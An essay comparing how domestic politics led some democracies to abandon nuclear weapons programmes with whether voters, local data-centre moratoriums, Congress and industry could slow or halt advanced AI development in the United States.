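The two main datasets disagree about Sweden and Australia. In the updated Singh and Way list, Sweden only explored nuclear weapons, while Australia actively pursued them from 1961 to 1973. Jo and Gartzke record a full programme in Sweden from 1946 to 1969 and none in Australia. The archives support Jo and Gartzke in that Sweden came closer to a weapon, but 1946 is an odd starting date, because Sweden's reactor company did not yet exist and parliament never approved the programme.

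On the stricter definition, which counts only active programmes, each dataset has just five established democracies besides the United States: Britain, France, India, Israel, and either Australia or Sweden. Each dataset therefore has only one established democracy that gave up a programme, Australia in some and Sweden in others. Argentina and Brazil could be added, since Singh and Way date the end of both programmes to 1990, a few years after civilian government returned. But both countries had only recently become democracies, and both were under military rule when they began active pursuit.

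Researchers disagree even about when some countries first had a bomb. Jo and Gartzke date Israel's to 1966, Robichaud to 1967, and Singh and Way to 1969. Both datasets have India acquiring nuclear weapons in 1988, fourteen years after it exploded a nuclear device. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, warns that the data on abandoned programmes may be incomplete as well as inaccurate. Democracies eventually open their archives, so historians may know more about their abandoned plans than about those of dictatorships. That would make democracies look more likely to give up nuclear programmes than they are.

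More studies do not solve the problem if they use the same data. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of new research in 2014, noted that most of the contributors writing on the spread of nuclear weapons used or adapted the same two datasets. Agreement among such studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

The political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables from this literature in 2016. He checked whether each kept its effect when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether models built on some cases could predict the rest. No variable consistently explained or predicted which countries sought the bomb. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely accept his criticism, including his point that there are more explanations than cases. But they stress that a weak correlation doesn't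 prove a factor has no effect, because researchers often measure factors badly.

The usual index of democracy scores a country on its institutions, so it cannot show whether a prime minister needed his party's consent, as Tage Erlander did in Sweden, or could decide with a few colleagues. Solingen and Malnight prefer to look at whether the ruling coalition wants to open the economy to the world. That may work better for decisions since the 1970s than for Sweden and Switzerland, which were open trading economies both when they considered the bomb and when they gave up their plans.

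The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested how well models built on data from one period predicted others, and concluded that the causes had shifted. All eight democracies on the Singh and Way list began exploring nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. An average over sixty years combines their choices with those of governments that could build a bomb only by breaking the treaty or staying outside it.

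### Democracies that built the bomb

With so few cases, comparing them directly may be more informative. The table sets the four later nuclear democracies beside the three that stopped.

| Country | Parliament's part | Governing party | Money | Protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (decision 1947, test 1952) | Learned of the programme in 1948, after the decision | Most of it did not know | Very tight | None formally in 1947; NATO from 1949 |
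| France (steps from 1954, test 1960) | Funded plutonium reactors in 1952; main debate on a nuclear force came after the test | Unstable, divided coalitions | Tight, with a war in Algeria | The United States, through NATO |
| India (explosives work from 1964, first test 1974) | Debated the option from 1964; had no say on the test | Divided, with many members wanting a bomb | Very tight | None; sought guarantees without success |
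| Israel (reactor from the late 1950s) | Heard in 1960 of a peaceful reactor; no open debate on a weapon | Leaders disagreed in private | Tight; private donations helped | None, but French technical help |
| Sweden | Limited research in 1958, before any decision to build | Openly split | Affordable, but the services competed for it | American help, unpromised |
| Switzerland | Debated the option before any decision to build | Social Democrats split; other large parties in favour | Affordable on official estimates | None |
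| Australia | Little part | Cabinet divided | Affordable on official estimates | The United States, through ANZUS |

A tight budget clearly doesn't stop a determined government. All four countries that built the bomb were under more financial strain than Sweden or Switzerland. Having a protector doesn't explain who built the bomb either, since France had one and built it, while Switzerland had none and did not. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, code allied protection by level, together with the threat a country faced and its strength against its adversaries. A yes or no in a table is certainly too crude to describe Sweden's protection.

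The sharpest contrast is between Britain and Sweden, because Labour and the Swedish Social Democrats had much in common. In October 1946 two British economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, objected to the cost of a plant for making bomb material. The following January Prime Minister Clement Attlee decided to build a bomb in a small group of ministers that included neither of them. Parliament heard about it sixteen months later, in a brief answer to an arranged question. Labour later fought bitterly over nuclear weapons, but by then Britain had them. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, had also hoped to settle the matter quietly, but in Sweden the fight began before any decision to build.

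France committed itself to the bomb in stages rather than by a single vote. In 1952 the National Assembly approved reactors that could make plutonium and rejected a Communist proposal to rule out military use. Ministers then prepared a test largely in secret. Parliament's main fight over the bomb came in the autumn of 1960, months after the first explosion. The government made its nuclear force a matter of confidence, so deputies who opposed it could stop it only by bringing down the government, and their motions of censure failed.

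India debated the bomb early and openly, which makes it the most awkward case for the view that debate favours restraint. After the Chinese test of October 1964, members of the ruling Congress Party pressed Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri to build a bomb. He resisted, partly because of the cost, but allowed work on "peaceful" nuclear explosives. Fuhrmann and Horowitz recount that in 1969 members of the Indian atomic energy commission decided to build a small reactor without the permission of Indira Gandhi, then prime minister. She kept the plans for the 1974 nuclear test within a small circle.

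Israel's parliament had the least influence of the four. In December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor at Dimona served peaceful purposes, and Israel has never officially acknowledged having the bomb. The evidence on who argued for what is also thinnest for Israel. Watterson, reviewing *Nuclear Decisions*, a book that compares nine programmes, complains that missing evidence makes some of its claims hard to accept. Watterson names Israel among the more difficult cases and Britain among the better documented.

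### Elections and checks on leaders

The record does not show that democracies give up nuclear programmes more often than other states. Attlee, Gandhi and Ben-Gurion were all elected, and none of them needed permission from voters or parliament to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that nuclear programmes are unusually secret and leave leaders wide discretion even in democracies. They know of no country that made a sustained effort to build the bomb without its leader's support.

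There is a better case for the narrower claim that a democracy is more likely to give up a weapons programme when its leader needs the consent of organised opponents within the governing party, and they find out before the country is committed. Sweden met these conditions, Britain did not, and in India the organised pressure within the party was largely in favour of the bomb. But the conditions are not necessary for restraint, since Switzerland stopped without such a split in its governing majority, and in Australia the decisive arguments took place in cabinet. They may also partly reflect the outcome they are meant to explain, because a leader set on the bomb has every reason to hide his plans from his party.

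Saunders (2019) argues in *The Domestic Politics of Nuclear Choices* that domestic politics matters most when the threat is very uncertain and when leaders have an incentive to keep nuclear policy in their own hands. Sweden and Australia fit the first condition, because informed people there disagreed for years about how much danger they were in. The second condition helps explain why domestic politics can lead a country to build a bomb as easily as to decide against one. A leader who keeps control can bypass people who would have objected and build the bomb, as Attlee did.

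Timing seems to matter more than parliament's formal powers. The French assembly could have refused the money in 1960, and British and Indian members of parliament could in principle have done so after their countries' first tests. None of these parliaments ended the programme once a bomb existed. Swedish members only had to withhold approval for a bomb that nobody had built.

Democracies may be better at keeping a promise not to build nuclear weapons than at making one. Way and Weeks cite work by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan suggesting that democracies' commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty last longer than those of other states. Part of the difference probably comes from which democracies joined, since India and Israel never did. Still, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia have kept their promise for about half a century through many changes of government, while Iraq and Libya ran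 weapons programmes as members of the treaty.

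## The case that domestic politics could halt a national push for advanced AI

Swedish opponents of the bomb only had to keep parliament from approving it. People who think a democracy could stop or delay advanced AI from within are looking for similar opportunities, where a company or government needs permission, money or electricity that somebody can withhold.

### Who has to agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out a general theory of such openings in *Veto Players* (2002). He defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some get their position from a constitution, such as a president or a second chamber, and others from party politics, such as a coalition partner. Veto points are the stages at which these players decide.

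Tsebelis expects policy to be harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. An extra veto player doesn't make change harder if its preferences fall between those of the others, because any change that suits both extremes will suit it too.

Political disagreement therefore leaves the existing situation in place. Sweden had no bomb in 1958, so a deadlock left it without one. But American AI companies can already train new models with their own money and without a federal licence. A national limit would change that, and anyone whose agreement it needs could block it.

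When a company wants to build a data centre, however, the status quo is that nothing gets built, and changing that usually takes local approval, water and a grid connection. A publicly funded AI project would also need money from Congress. On this theory, domestic opponents have a better chance of stopping government projects and new construction than research that companies already do in their existing buildings.

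### Technologies left unbuilt

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember the dangerous weapons that exist and forget the ones nobody built. By his count, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

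Maas adds that such decisions are easy to miss in hindsight. Once a state has dropped a promising technology, people tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced for it had it been workable.

He admits that many of these projects ended because they looked too expensive or unworkable, and others because of infighting or political instability. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few. Fights over budgets and between agencies are domestic politics too, so this is less damaging to the domestic case than it may seem. But it gives little support to the idea that public fear of AI would be enough to halt a national push.

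The list can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it doesn't count the technologies that governments wanted and got. Governments also paid for nearly all the projects that Maas says states deliberately dropped, so a single ministry or agency could often end them. He names three features that helped past restraint but that he found weaker or absent in AI: a long development with no profitable product along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Since he wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT, public aversion has grown a great deal, but AI now has even more profitable uses and several rival developers.

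A better precedent for private industry is American nuclear power, the subject of AI Impacts' essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied only about 20% since the late 1980s. The essay blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept adding rules until new plants no longer made economic sense. This required neither a ban on reactors nor a police state, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

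AI Impacts answers the usual objection, that the work would move abroad, by arguing that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities and that such clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Countries that build new reactors still use designs from before 1970, which suggests that no other country took over the American lead in reactor design. AI Impacts also argues that governments can more easily stop people from inventing something than from copying it.

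Regulation probably wasn't the only reason reactor orders fell. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt orders, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. Still, the example shows that an industry with strong official backing can stall without any national decision to stop it. But American utilities kept running the reactors they had, and a halt to new data centres would likewise leave the old ones in use.

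### What voters want and what they have blocked

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

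A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* the same month found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They might accept a series of delays but reject a ban, much as many Swedes could accept freedom of action. They also have no obvious party to turn to. In the poll that Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

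Voters have been much firmer about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. They passed five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected thirteen measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for certain projects, including any that use more than 20 megawatts of electricity. This rule is close to the one Swiss voters rejected in 1963.

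These results are striking but don't measure national opinion. Nine of the 40 contests were non-binding, and 21 were in Ohio. Towns that vote on data centres have often already had a dispute over one.

State governments have moved more slowly. In June the New York legislature passed a package that included a one-year halt on data centre permits (French (2026), *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July Governor Kathy Hochul created the first statewide moratorium by executive order, covering new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. In August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York.

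Political pressure over data centres has kept growing. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported in October that lawmakers in Virginia, the centre of the American industry, had proposed moratoriums (*Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026). By early December, a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to New York's governor, Kathy Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). That week in Washington state, Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice advocates asked for a moratorium (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

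Ferguson's position points to a weakness in this opposition. Many of its supporters object to data centres' effects on their electricity, water and surroundings, and a governor can offer to fix those problems without stopping construction. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, counted almost 400 new ones in the states and Congress in a year. The share that offered or increased incentives for developers fell from about 32% in his previous survey to 11%. Withdrawing a subsidy makes a data centre more expensive, but a rich company may build it anyway.

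The midterm elections made a wider slowdown more likely. Democrats won control of at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, their first majority since before the 2010 elections. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) links the fall to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centres, though analysts disagreed about how long a pause might last.

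Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible pauses put around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). This is the best available figure for how local politics might affect construction, but it forecasts how much capacity pauses could affect, not how much they will. Tech share prices fell, but investors were also worried about interest rates and the return on AI spending, so the fall doesn't measure political risk alone.

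### National politics

Opponents have achieved much less in Washington. Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Republicans largely share Trump's position, while several leading Democrats want sweeping regulation. The administration has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

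Some bills in Congress would instead restrict AI companies. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one that would forbid companies to release the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump could veto a new bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

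The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. Legislators and voters can hardly use a review to challenge a model if they don't know what the reviewers look for.

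In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. It had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date.

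The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. None of the commitments with deadlines limits what a company may train. The task force that negotiated them was also meant to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). An auditor could still matter politically by finding something alarming that became public, as the Swiss inquiry into the Mirage purchase did.

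Unlike the Swedish commanders who wanted the bomb, the leaders of the AI companies have asked for a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that rivals that agree to slow their progress break antitrust law and give customers less for their money.

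According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone and that the companies may ask the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. But senior employees at several of the companies had said in July that their employers were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If the plaintiffs win, the companies could slow down together only with the government's help.

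Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work did not need to wait for one. Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. So a senator who wants tougher rules on AI may also help block the companies' own attempt at restraint.

### The nuclear mechanisms and their counterparts

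| Mechanism in the nuclear cases | Possible AI counterpart | Strength in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A split ruling party | Republicans in Congress break with Trump over AI | Weak: their voters are divided, but most of their politicians follow him |
| Appropriations | Congress refuses money for a federal AI project | Strong against a public project, weak against private spending |
| Rival claimants for money | Households and other industries compete for electricity, and investors find better uses for capital | Fairly strong, but more likely to delay than to stop |
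| A procurement scandal | A public AI project fails expensively, or a large data-centre builder collapses | Possibly strong, but impossible to plan |
| A supplier's terms | Limits on advanced chips and the machines that make them | Strong against most countries, weak against the United States |
| A popular vote | Local votes on data centres | Strong over single sites, with no direct power over AI models |

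The split in the ruling party did more than any other factor to delay the Swedish bomb, but it has one of the weakest parallels in the United States. Tage Erlander had not publicly committed himself to a bomb when his party divided, whereas Trump has publicly committed himself to advanced AI. A future Democratic president might be easier to restrain, because three-quarters of Democrats think AI is moving too fast and a president who ignored them could face an organised revolt. The risk of a revolt would depend on how much those voters cared about AI compared with other issues.

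Congress's control of funding could become more important if the government took over more of AI development. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If Congress refused to fund such contracts, the companies would lose a customer but could keep developing their models. Congress could much more easily stop a training project that the government owned.

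Competition for electricity is a closer match. Like the Swedish army and navy, households may resist a project they expect to pay for, in their case through higher bills. They can also complain to the state commissions that regulate many electricity prices. But a company can weaken this opposition by paying for its own power station.

The case for supplier control is that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, as AI Impacts points out. A small country building its own advanced AI would depend on these companies much as Swiss industry depended on foreign uranium. The United States controls much of the chain but still needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Suppliers could therefore help the US government carry out a decision to restrain AI, but would probably not force it to make one.

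### One training cluster from financing to operation

Suppose an American company wants to build a cluster of chips that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, to train its next model. The table follows the project from the first loan to the finished product. The lengths of delays are rough estimates unless they are set by law.

| Stage | Who could stop it | For how long | Could the work move? |
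|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | Lenders, investors, or a large customer | Until credit eases | Yes, to a company with more cash |
| Site | Local officials or voters; a state government | Six months to a year for a typical pause, indefinitely for a ban | Yes, to another town or state |
| Electricity and water | Utilities and state regulators | Possibly years | Yes, but each new site brings its own wait |
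| Chips | The supplier, or Washington through trade rules | As long as the refusal lasts | With difficulty, because there are few suppliers |
| Training | The company itself; Congress through a new law | No present limit | Yes, to existing data centres or abroad |
| Release | The company, perhaps after a government review | 30 days, if the company agrees | Yes, because a finished model is software that people can copy |

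Financing is a more serious obstacle for smaller builders than for the largest companies. In November the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose to a record. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by similar firms. If a lender refused a loan, a smaller company might have to give up its cluster, but a richer one could buy the site and carry on.

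At the next stage, the project would be 50 times the size that triggers a public vote in Grove City. A refusal there would stop that building, but it would not give the town a veto over the national effort, because the company needs only one town to agree.

The company needs only one town to accept. If it has ten suitable towns, each with an 80% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, it has about an 89% chance of finding a site. Even if each town has a 95% chance of refusing, the company still has about a 40% chance.

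Towns don't decide independently, though, since campaigners copy one another and a statewide moratorium removes many sites at once. This explains why New York's one-year pause worried the industry. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, describe fears that it would embolden Democrats across the country. A company that can build in Texas instead loses the time it takes to find land and power there. If the states with the most spare land and electricity paused together, the company might lose a year or more.

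Even if a moratorium stopped a company from building new data centres, it could train a model by diverting computing power from other uses in its existing ones. It would then have less computing power for its customers, and would probably have to settle for a smaller model or a longer training run. A building moratorium would therefore slow the largest projects first and leave much of the current work untouched.

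To stop the training itself, Congress could require a licence for any run above a certain size. Developers could not necessarily avoid this by moving abroad, because American law can apply to residents and companies working in other countries, as AI Impacts notes. But this would take a new law, which would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

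## The case that domestic politics could not halt it

A federal licence for large training runs would control AI development directly, but sceptics doubt that a democracy would adopt one or could keep it. They think AI differs from the bomb in who pays for it, who benefits, who is competing to build it and how it improves.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's main geopolitical use is in weapons. They add that a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can withhold. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced chips, but smugglers have taken many of them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Finally, even one old bomb transforms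 a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

This gradual rise is a problem for domestic opponents. Swedes understood what it would mean to own a bomb, so parliament could refuse one. AI companies keep releasing somewhat better models, and no release is the obvious one to vote on. Swedish officials also struggled to say where protection research ended and weapon design began, but a bomb still needed large plants that parliament would have had to pay for.

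*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the differences are large, and notes that no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger of AI. But the comparison can still supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show which mistakes to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

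The works in the review cover the early development of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Countries that considered a bomb and gave it up are not among its main themes, so the comparison with Sweden, Switzerland and Australia is largely untested. Vermeer (2024) suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that genetic engineering may be a better model if AI proves both dangerous and easy to obtain.

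### Who pays and who benefits

In 1966 Swedish ministers held up weapons preparations by withholding 3 million kronor. No American budget vote could delay AI in the same way. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million. Ferguson lists nine constraints on the AI race, including chips, electricity, capital and public hostility, and notes that American regulation is not one of them.

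Private money has limits too. Ferguson calculates that an investment of $9 trillion would need about $2.7 trillion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return. If investors stopped expecting that much revenue, construction would slow, but voters could not choose when. A better reply is that governments can regulate what they do not fund, as American nuclear regulators did with private utilities.

The argument from AI's civilian benefits is harder to answer. Going without a bomb affected few Swedes' daily lives, and the country kept its reactors. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects restraint to become politically harder as the economy, the armed forces and ordinary users come to depend on AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

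His answer is to let people keep using existing models while governments stop the training of more powerful ones. This resembles Sweden's choice to keep nuclear electricity without building a bomb, and would make a halt much easier to accept. But the next AI model may be both a better product and a greater danger, so users would have to give up improvements they wanted. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models would also lose money.

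### Great powers in a race

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia never expected to lead the world in nuclear weapons, and the powers that did compete for that lead all built the bomb. The three countries' restraint did little to change the balance between the superpowers, whereas an American halt could change which country leads in AI.

The American security think tank NIPP (2026) argues that regulation would do little to calm the rivalry with China and would probably hurt the United States more. It says China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. On this view, even a president who feared advanced AI would have to keep building it.

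In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this with a model in which two states can each race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, drawing on surveys of AI researchers for the risk figure.

As a simplified example, suppose two rival countries are equally matched, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, and racing guarantees victory, it has an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of disaster. Racing is then the worse choice if disaster is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. But if the rival is already racing, pausing does not remove the danger, because the rival's loss of control would harm both countries.

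The full model also varies the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It has four kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Leading state | State behind | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear losing control more than they value winning |
| Trust | Pauses if the other does | Pauses if the other does | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being cheated |
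| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The state behind sees a chance to overtake and fears disaster less |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Each fears the other's victory more than disaster |

Domestic politics could make a government take the danger more seriously, which would favour a pause. But if only Americans became more alarmed, the result could be subversion, with China racing while the United States paused. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it cannot show whether a worried public would change its government's policy. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, although two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

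The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing in 2024 on the grounds that a large lead would let the United States slow down later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that he assumed China would not start a preventive war and that American leaders would use their lead for safety. It adds that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. The lead might also be short. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project shows how quickly rivals could learn an AI leader's main ideas.

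A joint pause would therefore need some way to check compliance. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite distrusting each other. Voter pressure may thus be more useful for getting a great power to negotiate than for getting it to stop alone, which was much less risky for Sweden.

### An American promise not to exploit a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine restraint that the United States could exercise alone, meaning a decision not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They leave aside the option of not building such AI. Their aim is to prevent a rival from attacking out of fear of what the United States might do with its lead.

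Patell and Guest think it would be hard to make such a promise believable. A penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful. A later president might also have different intentions. They doubt that Americans would punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary and gained from it, even though voters often punish leaders who break public promises.

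Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say before any first strike, although several bills to strengthen congressional war powers have failed. A more speculative idea is to keep many American AI chips in another country, which could destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. They think that several measures together might reassure a rival that was uncertain about American power and intentions, but would probably fail with one convinced that the United States meant to destroy it.

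Such a promise could weaken one motive for racing, since rivals would have less to fear from an American lead. But it would leave American companies free to build the technology. The next president could reverse the promise, and could also reverse an American decision to stop building. A later Swedish government could also have changed its mind about the bomb, but it would have needed years to build one. An American company that still had its chips could resume training much sooner.

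### Progress without new buildings

Opponents of AI can see a data centre and try to block it, but they have much less chance of stopping a better algorithm. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. He says the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that California's law on frontier AI covers only models above that level. A national licence with the same threshold would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

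Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After a one-year building moratorium, a model that once needed a one-gigawatt cluster might need about 330 megawatts, or only 17 at the highest estimate, which would be below the limit that triggers a public vote in Grove City, Ohio.

This overstates how easily a company could escape a moratorium. It would be catching up with last year's model while competitors with more computing power moved ahead. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) also explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, though he expects this to slow AI-driven progress only slightly. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting it would probably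 slow the search for better algorithms too.

Regulators could instead limit a model's capabilities, however a company achieved them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, but Kaplan warns that it does not capture the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. The limits would also be voluntary, so voters would have to trust the companies to keep them.

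### What delay would mean for AI

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to wait. The system he has in mind would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather large groups of chips in monitored data centres, restrict some research and let countries inspect one another. He then considers developments that could make this impossible, and the table gives his ratings for some of them beside their nearest equivalents in Sweden.

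| Development in AI | How reversible Barnett thinks it is | Nearest Swedish equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips | Difficult | Uranium and heavy water outside inspection |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | FOA's knowledge of weapon design |
| A company trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | A finished bomb, which Sweden never had |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Reliance on nuclear electricity, but not on a bomb |
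| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible | Lobbying by the armed forces |

Barnett worries most about a dangerous model because running it may take only a few chips, though training it may take 10,000 to 100,000. The largest open models are about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a company deleted its copies, other governments could not be sure that none remained.

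Postponing a decision could therefore have the opposite effect to the one it had in Sweden. Nobody built the missing plants while Swedish politicians waited, so after ten years a bomb was still five and a half years away. In the United States, companies keep training models in the absence of a political decision. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

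To get the kind of delay that helped Inga Thorsson, opponents of advanced AI would have to win a majority for a pause while the government decided what to do. Barnett suggests less demanding steps that would keep a later halt possible, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and developing ways to monitor training. These steps would reverse Sweden's hedging, which kept open the option of building nuclear weapons later.

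The weakest part of his argument is the deadline. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning supports inexpensive precautions, but it could also justify a costly halt at almost any time, because no evidence could show that the halt was too soon. He also says that governments willing to accept less certainty would not need such thorough monitoring. Waiting has some advantages for people who want strict limits, since job losses or a serious accident could turn today's unease into majority support for them.

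### Middle powers that rely on other countries' models

A closer parallel to the three nuclear cases may be a middle power that uses American or Chinese AI without trying to build its own leading model. Such a country would resemble a Sweden that gave up the bomb because it trusted American protection.

The United States showed the risk of such dependence in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access.

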